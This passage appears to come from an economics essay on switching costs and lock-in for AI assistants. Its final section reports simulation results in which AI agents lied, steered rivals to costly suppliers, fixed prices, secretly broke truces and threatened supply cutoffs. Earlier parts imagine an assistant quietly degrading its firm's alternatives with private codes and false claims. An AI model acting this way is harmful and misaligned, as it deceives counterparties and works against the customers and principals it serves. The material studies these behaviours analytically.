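Network effects, unlike switching costs, tie customers to other people's choices rather than their own past ones. A product has network effects when each user gains from others using it, either directly, as with telephones, or because a popular product attracts more add-ons. If most accountants near the joinery can open the assistant's files and few can open the rival's, a joinery that switches will have fewer accountants to choose from, on top of the work of moving. People join the network they think others will join, so expectations can decide which product wins. In Klemperer's example, if everyone believes that Microsoft could always win the market back with a better product, everyone may choose Microsoft even if it never makes one.

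Network effects give a large company a reason to keep its products incompatible with those of smaller competitors. Suppose one bookkeeping product has 8,000 users and another has 2,000, and each is worth more to its users the more people they can exchange files with. Compatibility would give both products a network of 10,000. The large company's customers would gain 2,000 contacts while the small company's would gain 8,000, and the large company would lose the advantage of having a larger network.

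Companies can also favour compatibility because it lets them charge more. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model in which a customer needs two components and two companies make both. Suppose company A can make an invoice reader for £4 and a tax module for £6, and company B's costs are the other way round. If the parts work together, the customer buys each from the cheaper maker, which charges just under its competitor's cost of £6, so the customer pays about £12 in total. If the parts don't work together, each company can supply a full set for £10, and competition brings the price down to that. The customer therefore pays less when the products are incompatible, even though a set from one company costs £10 to make and the cheapest combination would cost £8.

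That result depends on there being only two companies. With more, customers often do better when parts from different companies work together. Overall, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that "firms probably seek incompatibility too often", especially dominant ones. They advise regulators to look closely when a company with market power creates switching costs even though compatibility would have been no more expensive. Similarly, standard account codes are no harder for the bookkeeping assistant to write than private ones, so difficulty would not explain a drift towards private codes.

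### Making a rival's costs rise

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that increasing a competitor's costs is often a better strategy than the classic one of selling at a loss until the competitor gives up. Selling at a loss requires a lot of money, and the profit comes later, if at all. When a competitor's costs rise, it cuts its output immediately, which lets the attacking company raise its price or take more of the market even if the competitor stays in business. Raising a competitor's costs may also be cheap. For example, a compulsory product standard can shut out competitors and cost the company that promoted it almost nothing.

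Their model has one dominant company and many small ones that take the market price as given. The dominant company chooses its price and how far to pursue a tactic that raises the small companies' costs. The tactic is sure to pay if it raises the market price, at the dominant company's current output, by more than it raises that company's own average cost. The price increase is

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε_d / ((1 − σ)·ε_s))

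ΔMC is the increase in the small companies' marginal cost, which is what it costs them to supply one more unit, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities ε_d and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the small companies' supply respond to price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dominant company has half the market, ε_d is 0.5 and ε_s is 1. Half of the cost increase then passes into the price, so a tactic that adds £4 to the small companies' marginal cost raises the price by £2. The tactic is profitable if it adds less than £2 to the dominant company's own average cost. If customers would give up the product at the slightest price rise, ε_d is very large and the dominant company gains almost nothing from the tactic.

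Salop and Scheffman give examples from outside software. In one US case, the retailer Broadway-Hale may have persuaded suppliers not to sell to its competitor Klor's. In another, according to an earlier analysis by Oliver Williamson, an industry-wide wage agreement did more harm to small companies that relied on labour than to large ones that relied on machines. A tactic that increases costs and prices without making the product more attractive lowers total welfare. Some tactics, such as a product standard, might also increase demand, in which case the benefit has to be weighed against the higher price.

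The assistant that stops recording details for the rival's reports is doing something similar. The rival now has to collect those details itself, so it either charges the joinery firm more or produces worse reports. But unlike a retailer, which has no duty to look after its competitors' interests, the assistant works for the joinery firm, whose options it makes worse.

### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

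The executives in Shleifer and Vishny's model are a closer match, because they act against the people they work for. Suppose the joinery's workshop manager runs computer-controlled cutters better than any available replacement could. The table uses invented figures, in thousands of pounds, to compare the best amount to spend on cutters with the larger amount the manager prefers. The manager's pay is half the difference between the joinery's profit if it keeps the manager and its profit if it hires a replacement.

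| | Best for the firm | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on cutters | 100 | 144 |
| Profit with this manager, before pay | 100 | 96 |
| Profit with the best replacement | 20 | 0 |
| Manager's pay | 40 | 48 |
| Left for the owner | 60 | 48 |

The owner loses 12, of which 4 is waste and 8 goes to the manager. Shleifer and Vishny separate these losses because a project can be worthwhile in itself and still leave the owners worse off by strengthening the manager's bargaining position. In this example, the waste would be hard to spot in the accounts. The loss of the alternative is much larger, since a replacement who could have earned the firm 20 would now earn it nothing. They note that a board may easily see that a project has made the company more dependent on its manager, but remain unsure whether the project was worth the money.

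Buying the cutters entrenches the manager only if the firm can't easily recover the money. If it could resell them for what it paid, a new manager would sell them. Hiring extra staff doesn't entrench a manager much either, because a successor can dismiss them.

Managers can also entrench themselves by keeping agreements informal. If employees or suppliers trust the manager personally, the company loses that trust when the manager leaves. Shleifer and Vishny cite Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. They use the same idea to explain why a company's shares may jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing the executive would have been a mistake. After a death, the company stops paying the salary and keeps many of the relationships, whereas a dismissed executive can take them elsewhere.

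A rule that the assistant keeps only in its memory, such as which timber merchant's invoices include delivery, is like a handshake deal. If the assistant wrote the rule in the ledger, it would help any successor. Someone comparing two versions of the assistant could check how much of what each has learned about the firm is in records that other people can use.

The workshop manager who makes themselves hard to replace collects the higher pay, but a model has no salary, so its maker collects the profit, even if nobody at the company chose the conduct that produced it. Measures aimed at a manager's personal motives therefore don't carry over easily to models. Shleifer and Vishny mention generous severance pay, for example, which gives an executive less reason to resist removal.

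They also accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the company, even though they entrench the manager. Similarly, the assistant's memory of the joinery's habits helps the joinery but also makes the assistant harder to replace.

### What competition authorities have ordered

Competition authorities have acted against several companies that made rivals harder to reach or use. In the most recent case, regulators ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to other companies' AI chatbots. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the European Commission began examining new WhatsApp terms in 2025, fearing they would leave users with only Meta's assistant. Meta then offered to admit competitors for a fee, which the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said was too high for them to sustain.

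On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three of Meta's defences in its full decision: that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. It ordered Meta to bring back the earlier conditions, including free service messages. The order is an interim measure to prevent damage during the investigation, so it doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law.

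A ban or a fee of this kind may make a rival chatbot harder for WhatsApp users to reach, even if the chatbot is just as good as before. That raises the switching cost for people who chose WhatsApp to message friends, perhaps years before it had an assistant.

Farrell and Klemperer describe two older orders. In 2004 the European Commission ruled that Microsoft had abused its market power by withholding interface information that competitors needed to make their products work with Windows. It ordered Microsoft to supply the information even if intellectual property rights protected it. The Swedish competition authority objected to Scandinavian Airlines' frequent-flyer scheme. A newcomer flying one or two routes couldn't offer points useful across a whole network, so the scheme made entry harder without improving any flight. The airline had to change the scheme from October 2001, and Norway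 made a similar decision in April 2002.

In all of these cases, a company deliberately chose the terms, designs or prices, so none of them shows how regulators would treat conduct that a model had learned.

### Where AI suppliers could build switching costs

Companies that sell access to AI models don't yet have much of this power. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, describes the switching costs for raw model access as minimal. Its argument starts from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. When companies sell the same product and buyers can switch freely, competition drives the price down to the cost of producing one more unit. Several companies offer similar models and have similar costs, and customers can compare the models on public benchmarks.

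Prices like that wouldn't pay for the data centres. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will have invested $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover this in five years at a 5% profit margin, the industry would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current output. They doubt that one company will get far enough ahead to become a monopoly. They therefore expect AI companies to move from selling models to selling products and services that customers can't easily replace.

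Cloud computing also began as a business of renting out machines. According to Narayanan and Kapur, cloud providers escaped thin margins partly by charging customers to take their data out and by using contracts that commit them to a level of spending. They expect AI companies to seek similar protection in several ways.

| Source of protection | What would hold a customer | What could weaken it |
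|---|---|---|
| Stored data and workflows | Memory, document indexes and custom processes built around one product | Open standards, and data that sits in other companies' software |
| Add-ons and developers | A wider choice of extras on the most popular product | Efforts so far have failed or remained too thin to matter |
| Contracts and bundles | Multi-year deals, prepaid credits, AI included in software the customer already has | Buyers who demand portability, and antitrust regulators |
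| Habits and skills | Loss of unaided skill, training in one vendor's tools, attachment to a model's personality | Narayanan and Kapur name nothing specific |

They cite the protest that brought GPT-4o back as evidence of attachment. They also suggest a subtler obstacle to switching. When customers can't judge the quality of work even after it is done, as with much legal advice, they rely on reputation and trust instead of comparing suppliers. A firm may then stay with its supplier even though moving would cost almost nothing. The example of the joinery owner and the tax return fits this description fairly well.

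Narayanan and Kapur worry most about AI agents sold as "digital workers". They see Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as an early example. Such an agent could take part in every team's work and come to hold the company's unwritten knowledge. Unless its maker builds in a way to move that knowledge, they write, the agent becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". The company would depend on the agent as an office depends on a secretary with a private filing system, but the dependence would extend to the whole company. Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to resist this product more than any other because it would be so hard to remove.

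The essay is a forecast, and its historical argument is open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition kept margins thin in railways, electricity and telecoms, but they acknowledge that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes this mainly to regulation. If Kshirsagar is right, AI companies may have less to fear from selling plain model access and less need for lock-in. The essay also discusses what companies want, which doesn't establish how their models behave.

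An assistant doesn't set the terms of contracts, but its ordinary work can affect how readable the stored data is, how much the office manager still understands and how attached users become. These are where an assistant could weaken the alternatives to it without anyone planning it.

### Using several suppliers, and using AI to move

Customers can protect themselves with routing tools, which let a program send its requests to any of several AI providers. Narayanan and Kapur note that these tools have removed most of the technical work of switching. A company that uses one can give each task to a different supplier and drop any of them overnight. But the existence of these tools doesn't show how many customers switch, and they help most with plain model access, where lock-in was already weakest.

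Buyers have long kept a second supplier. Farrell and Klemperer describe models in which a buyer switches partly to improve its bargaining position, since a buyer who has learned a second product can credibly threaten to return to it. The joinery could run one month's invoices through the rival each year. It would pay twice for that month, but the office manager would learn the rival's screens and the owner would have a recent comparison of the two.

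Large buyers don't always manage this. US federal agencies used their purchasing rules in the late 1970s to push computer makers towards compatible systems. But a study of their mainframe purchases that decade, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, found that an agency still tended to buy from its existing supplier, even after allowing for other reasons the two might suit each other. The agencies had specialist purchasing staff, whereas the joinery's owner looks at software between jobs.

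AI may also make switching cheaper. Much of the joinery's switching cost was the labour of transferring ledgers and re-entering rules, and an AI agent could do much of this work. In the original invented figures, switching cost the joinery £150 a month. If an agent cut that to £50, the joinery's net outside option would rise from £650 to £750, and the assistant's margin would fall from £250 to £150. The rival therefore has a strong incentive to provide such an agent for free.

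Economists call an agent of this kind a converter, a device that makes incompatible products work together. Farrell and Klemperer point out that each company wants converters that bring customers in and wants to block those that help customers leave. The result depends on whether a company can block them by claiming intellectual property, keeping its formats secret or changing them often, because even a clever migration agent is of little use without access to the records.

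Even with full access, the agent can transfer only what the assistant has recorded. Someone has to work out the unwritten rules again from old invoices, and some of them will be wrong the first time. If the office manager has forgotten how to reconcile a bank account, the firm will have nobody who can tell whether the move went well.

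## Measuring switching costs and telling them from satisfaction

A customer who keeps renewing may be satisfied, stuck, inattentive or mistaken. A satisfied customer would stay even if switching took no money or effort. A stuck customer would prefer the alternative, but not by enough to justify the switch. An inattentive customer hasn't compared the product with the alternative lately, and a mistaken customer has compared them but misjudged which is better.

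In the original invented figures, the joinery firm is satisfied because it gets £900 a month from the assistant after paying the £100 fee, against £800 from the rival. If the maker raises the fee by £150, the firm would prefer the rival by £50, but it stays because moving would cost £150. The maker records a renewal in both cases.

Studies of AI products often try to infer from usage figures why users stay. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Some early groups of users kept returning to one model even as newer models came out, which the study attributes to "strong lock-in effects". But the figures would look the same if those users stayed because the model did the job well.

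By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) infers low switching costs from a survey in which 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two AI models. But someone who uses several assistants can still find one of them hard to give up. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, kept using Google's Gemini for personal hobbies because training another model on the same interests would take too much effort.

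Economists have developed better methods for other products, and four of them could work for AI systems.

### Comparing new customers with existing ones

A new customer has no records to move and no current plan to keep by default. If new and existing customers are offered the same products at the same prices, and existing customers choose the old product more often than new ones do, the difference is a sign of inertia.

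*Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) describes a study of about 8,000 employees at a large American company. Midway through the six years of data, the company replaced most of its health plans and made everyone choose again. After that, employees who did nothing kept their plan. The extra premium for more comprehensive cover then rose by $2,000.

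Handel compared people who joined the company in the year of the increase with people who had joined a year earlier. The groups had about 1,500 members each and were almost identical demographically. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover, which many of the earlier group still had. Using a model that also allowed for health and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. That figure doesn't distinguish people who didn't reconsider from people who found switching a nuisance.

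For the bookkeeping assistant, an investigator could compare the highest fees that new and existing customers would accept. If both products take equal effort to set up, a new firm would choose the assistant at any fee up to £200, the point at which both products are worth £800. The joinery would stay at any fee up to £350, so its switching cost is the difference of £150.

This calculation goes wrong if the assistant improves with use. Suppose £60 of its £1,000 value comes from what it has learned about the joinery. A new firm wouldn't get that £60 and would pay at most £140, so the difference would grow to £210. The investigator would then count £60 of better service as a switching cost. This is less of a problem for health plans, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* argues that much of a model's value builds up as people learn to work with it.

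The method needs data on customers who chose the rival, which the maker's own records won't contain. It also needs a change in price or quality after the existing customers made their choice. It can miss false beliefs altogether, because if the assistant's false claim about the rival has spread through the trade, new customers will believe it too.

### Separating taste from the effect of past use

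People who bought a brand last time are more likely to buy it again. The earlier purchase may have made them more likely to do so, which economists call state dependence, or they may have liked the brand all along.

Differences in taste can look like lock-in. Suppose half of all offices choose product A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, whatever they used before. Of the offices that chose A last month, 90% belong to the half that prefers it, so 82% of last month's A users choose it again. Only 18% of the offices that chose the other product switch to A. Past use appears to strongly affect what offices choose, even though this example has no switching costs.

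To separate the two, economists follow the same customers through many choices and fit a model in which each option gets a score:

score = α − β·price + γ·(1 if the customer used this option last time, otherwise 0) + chance

Each customer has their own α for each option, which represents lasting taste. The effect of past use is γ, and dividing it by β, the effect of price, converts it into money. If γ is 0.6 and each £1 increase in price lowers the score by 0.01, having used a product last time is worth as much as a £60 discount.

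Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied this problem in consumer packaged goods. The inertia remained after they allowed flexibly for differences in taste, and they ruled out temporary tastes that last for several purchases as the cause. They then considered how past purchases might produce inertia, including by creating a form of loyalty and by saving people the trouble of searching.

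A temporary discount can separate the effect of having used a system from other reasons for choosing it. Suppose a voucher persuades some offices to try A in March. If they are still unusually likely to choose A in April, at full price, then using it in March made them more likely to choose it again.

The estimated effect of past purchases depends on how the analyst treats the start of the data. Records usually begin partway through a customer's history, so the first recorded choice already reflects both taste and earlier purchases. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) used simulations and real shopping records to test popular shortcuts for handling this problem. The shortcuts could bias the estimate by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records.

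For AI models, the method would need records that follow each customer across suppliers while prices change. OpenRouter has many suppliers in one place, but its prices hardly move. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) found that only about 0.02% of the variation in price came from individual models changing their prices over time. The rest came from differences between models. This makes β very hard to estimate for a single model, and γ can't be converted into money without β.

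Even a good estimate of γ would combine the effects of the joinery's private filing codes and the office manager's preference for a familiar screen, and only the codes would count as erosion.

### Using events that change the cost of leaving

Phone number portability rules let customers keep their number when they switch networks. If such a rule takes effect and nothing else changes, any rise in departures comes from people who had stayed to keep their number. But networks may respond by cutting prices, and few customers would then leave even if the rule had made leaving much easier.

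The AI equivalent would be a new export tool, or an agent that moves a firm's ledgers to a rival system. An investigator would need departure rates and prices from before and after its release, ideally with a comparison group of customers who couldn't use it yet.

An event can also make staying take effort. When a bank replaces a payment card, subscribers typically have to give each service their new details or lose the subscription. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney's *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) uses these replacements to study ten large US services. It follows cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month around the replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

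People might have moved their subscriptions to another card instead of cancelling. To check, Einav and colleagues looked at other spending on the accounts. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely after the replacement, which suggests people hadn't abandoned the card.

They then fitted two models to the same drop. In the inattention model, subscribers notice the subscription in only some months, 18% of them for the average service. In the switching-cost model, subscribers always notice but have to make an effort, κ, to change anything. If v is the value of the service minus its price, they behave as follows:

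- In an ordinary month, cancelling takes effort, so they stay if v > −κ.
- When the card changes, renewing takes effort, so they stay only if v > κ.

Inertia raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% in the inattention model and 120% in the switching-cost model. Both models fit the data well. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more but call the evidence circumstantial.

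The two inequalities also show why some subscribers who leave weren't unhappy with the service. Suppose each subscriber would pay £10 to avoid the effort of cancelling or renewing. Someone who loses £6 a month on the service will keep paying until their card expires, while someone who gains £6 from it will let it lapse then because renewing isn't worth the effort.

Strulov-Shlain concludes in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He adds that the right remedy depends on why they don't cancel.

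The same test could be run on AI assistants sold by monthly card payment, using payment records from several months before and after each card replacement. It could reveal subscribers who are stuck or inattentive, but not those who are mistaken about the alternatives. For example, a joinery owner who wrongly believes that a rival assistant mishandles tax would enter the new card number and keep the subscription.

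### Paying people to try the alternative

Customers who are mistaken about an alternative may need to use it before they learn what it is like. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this with desktop users of Google and Bing. They recruited 2,354 people and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who kept it installed for two months.

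Allcott and colleagues asked one randomly assigned group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. This removed most of the effort of switching and made people pay attention to the choice, but only 1.2% moved to Bing.

The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then asked them to choose freely between search engines. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and 33% of the switchers, or about 19% of everyone who received the offer, kept Bing when the payments ended. Of the people who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. So some users had stayed with Google partly because they underrated Bing.

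A third group got $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no reminder to change back. Of those who did so, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When Allcott and colleagues asked people who kept Bing why, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

Together, these treatments can distinguish the reasons for staying. The table assumes that each customer has only one reason and that the alternative is better for everyone except the satisfied customer.

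| Why the customer stays | Asked to choose, with free help to move | Asked again after a paid trial | Moved to the alternative without a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Stays | Returns to the old product | Switches back |
| Stuck | Leaves | Keeps the alternative | Keeps the alternative |
| Inattentive | Leaves | Keeps the alternative | Keeps the alternative |
| Mistaken | Stays | Keeps the alternative | Keeps the alternative |

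Customers held back by switching costs react in the same way as inattentive ones, so the researchers needed a model to separate them. Switching costs deter only people who mildly prefer the alternative, while inattention can also keep people who strongly prefer it from switching. The researchers estimated that switching costs were negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. In their model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% without switching costs, inattention or false beliefs. Google would still have most of the market because most people prefer it.

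The experiment covered only desktop search, and its participants were younger and more educated than the average American adult. The people who accepted the money may also have been the least attached to Google. Trying a product can create a new habit as well as correct a false belief, and 57% of those who kept Bing said they had got used to it.

The investigator could pay the joinery to use the rival for three months, handle the transfer, and then let the owner choose between the two systems. This is probably the best test of whether the owner is mistaken about the rival. It requires recording the owner's opinions before and after the trial, and the final choice.

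A firm that tries a rival and then returns to its assistant may look satisfied even when the assistant has damaged the alternative. If the assistant has filled the ledgers with private codes, a rival working from them will do badly, and the owner will be right to go back. An accountant could rebuild a few months of ledgers from the original invoices and let the rival work from those too. If the rival does much better with the rebuilt ledgers, the assistant's ledgers are making it perform worse.

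### What studies of AI models have measured

Research on switching between AI models relies mostly on surveys and usage records. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. The rest may have found one that suits them, or they may be locked in.

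The survey also shows why random assignment matters. Of the people who used Anthropic's Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who got the offer to try Bing.

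Businesses also seem to experiment with several models more often than they come to rely on several. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used more than one model at a time. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues later used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), and found that most firms still concentrated their use on one model.

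Demirer and colleagues also found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Switching costs may explain why some firms keep paying the higher price, but those firms may also value something the intelligence measure leaves out, such as reliability.

Estimates of how strongly customers react to price are tentative. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise reduces use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. Lisk, using data from August 2025 to February 2026, estimates a reduction of 0.78% for groups of similar models from one provider, or 1.10% under a different assumption about how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter.

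Lisk's finding about where customers go is less sensitive to moderate changes in that assumption. When the price of an open-source or proprietary product rises, demand for other products of the same type responds about 15 times as strongly as demand for products of the other type. So a proprietary rival may be a much closer substitute for a proprietary model than a cheap open-source one is. Lisk suggests that companies may be keeping prices low to build lock-in, but acknowledges that the analysis can't separate this from other explanations.

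The loss of a caching discount is a switching cost that is easier to measure directly. A company that has recently processed a long text can store the result in a cache and charge less when the customer sends the text again. A customer who changes supplier loses that discount, at least on the first request. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports an experiment that sent identical histories to an existing supplier with a cache and a new supplier without one.

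For a history of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the new supplier charged 1,225% more than the existing supplier did with its cache discount. For 200,000 tokens, it charged 2,529% more, or about 26 times as much. The whole premium came from the discount that the customer gave up by leaving, since the new supplier charged 44–47% less than the existing supplier did without its cache.

A cache lowers the price of staying but doesn't change the rival's price, so an investigator shouldn't mistake it for damage to the rival. The experiment measured only the bill, and a new model might also use the same history less effectively.

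### Finding out who created the switching cost

Suppose one of these methods correctly shows that leaving would cost the joinery £150 a month. The figure would be the same whether ledgers are that hard to move from any bookkeeping product, the maker removed the export button, the assistant invented private codes, or the office manager never labelled anything.

Comparing different products doesn't separate switching costs from satisfaction. In Einav and colleagues' inattention model, inertia raised revenue by 14% at one service and 230% at another. The two services may attract different customers, so the gap doesn't show that the second company is to blame. Strulov-Shlain thinks the study was right not to explore these differences, because the comparison wouldn't be clean even with much more data. The cancellation data also can't show whether a company made cancelling unusually difficult,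 because they reveal only the combined effort of cancelling and renewing.

A change in the cost of leaving is more informative than a single measurement. If the cost jumps from £110 to £150 soon after an update to the assistant, and stays at £110 for firms that haven't received the update, the update is the likely cause. A slow rise is much weaker evidence, since records and habits accumulate with any product.

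Random assignment is better still. Suppose the maker gives each new firm one of two versions of the assistant at random, and leaving either would cost £50 at first. After a year, leaving version A costs £150 and leaving version B costs £110. Of the £100 increase with version A, £60 also occurs with version B, and the other £40 is due to the difference between the versions. (All of these figures are invented.)

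That £40 could still be a by-product unless the versions differ only in what their training rewarded. The investigator should also measure the value of staying and the value of the rival in each group, because version A might be both harder to leave and better at bookkeeping.

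## What business simulations show about agents that worsen others' choices

Comparing two versions of an assistant in real firms takes a year and needs the maker's cooperation. Simulated markets are quicker and record every price, sale and message, so researchers can see how an agent treats its competitors instead of inferring it from renewals. In the best-documented example, AI agents run vending machines.

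### A year of competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by giving them businesses to run, built Vending-Bench Arena as a competitive version of an earlier single-player test. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Usually four agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes out of business after missing ten payments in a row. The agents buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices and can see each other's prices and stock. They can also send each other money, goods and private emails. Andon Labs scores each agent on its profit.

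A simulation's instructions can add to the competitive pressure on agents. In the system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic quotes a prompt telling each agent to "maximize your profits relative to theirs" and warning that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down.

An agent with that goal gains when its competitors do badly, as the bookkeeping assistant would if its maker scored it on accuracy relative to a rival. Even a score based only on the agent's own profit would reward harming competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. A competitor that pays more for its stock has to charge more, so the agent can gain sales by raising that competitor's costs.

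### How the models treated their competitors

Andon Labs became concerned when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, co-founder Lukas Petersson recalls that searches of earlier models' transcripts had found little of interest. The search of Opus 4.6's transcripts found lies, price cartels and the exploitation of another agent's desperate situation.

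Opus 4.6's opponents in the Arena were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Andon Labs found, according to Inc., that Opus 4.6 deliberately steered competitors towards more expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. It also proposed that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Li and colleagues reproduce an email in which it made this proposal to Gemini 3 Pro and offered to share supplier contacts. Such an offer could help or harm a competitor, depending on what those suppliers charge.

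An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off the supply. Anthropic reports this finding from Andon Labs, which did not test the final version. Anthropic expects that version to behave at least modestly better.

This case comes closest to eroding an outside option, since a threat to stop supplying works only if buying elsewhere would be worse. But the competitor may have come to depend on Mythos Preview because it charged a lower wholesale price than other suppliers, which would leave the competitor's alternatives as good as before. To tell whether they got worse, an investigator would have to compare the prices the competitor could have gotten from other suppliers before and after the arrangement.

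Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models, and less price-fixing. In one run, however, Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate prices, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price.

Opus 4.8 did worse in the Arena than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but this is weak evidence that the tactics it didn't use were profitable, because most of its mistakes had nothing to do with scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped. Honesty may have made it a weaker negotiator, since Opus 4.7, which used deceptive tactics, talked suppliers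 down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier conduct. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It was also the only model to initiate price agreements in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, GPT-5.5 never did, and both finished ahead of Fable 5.

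In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Even after Andon Labs adjusted for this difference, Fable 5 sent emails proposing coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

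The next round, in July 2026, pitted Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed (Reece, 2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being asked and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

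It isn't clear that any of this increased profits. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic gives the same figure but reports that Sol won the Arena while paying customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5. The $11,182 may therefore come from the single-player test.

These tactics harm different people, and some of them help someone too.

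| Conduct | Models | Who has worse choices | Who may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering competitors to expensive suppliers | Opus 4.6 | Competitors, and customers if prices rise | The expensive suppliers |
| Agreeing on a minimum price | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers | All the sellers |
| Secretly undercutting the agreed price | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 | Competitors who trusted the agreement | Customers |
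| Making a competitor depend on it for stock | Early Mythos Preview; Fable 5 planned to | The competitor, if it can no longer buy well elsewhere | The competitor at first, if the stock is cheap |
| Giving discounts for following its retail prices | Opus 5 | Customers | Competitors that accept |

### How a price agreement worsens a customer's alternatives

A price agreement makes the customer's alternative more expensive without making any drink worse or any machine harder to reach. In an invented example, a customer would pay up to $4.00 for a soda, machine A charges $2.00, and machine B charges $2.10. Buying from A leaves the customer $2.00 better off, and the outside option, buying from B, is worth $1.90.

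If only A raised its price to $2.50, buying there would be worth just $1.50 to the customer, who would go to B instead. If both machines charge $2.50, buying from B is also worth $1.50, so the customer has no better option and pays 50 cents more. The joinery's assistant could worsen the alternatives and leave its maker to raise the fee later, but here the sellers worsen the alternative and collect the higher price at the same time.

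Sol's one-cent cut shows why such agreements often break down. Suppose 90 customers a day divide equally between three machines that all charge $2.15. Each seller makes 65 cents a drink on 30 drinks, or $19.50 a day. If Sol charges $2.14 and every customer notices, it makes 64 cents a drink on 90 drinks, or $57.60. Its competitors sell nothing, and customers save a cent a drink. The number of broken truces therefore measures bad faith between sellers, and customers may be better off when that number is higher.

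Prices can also stay high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. If Sol's competitors respond to the cut by starting a price war at $1.60, each seller makes only $3 a day. After three days, Sol has earned less in total than if it had stayed at $2.15. An agent that expects this response has a reason not to cut its price.

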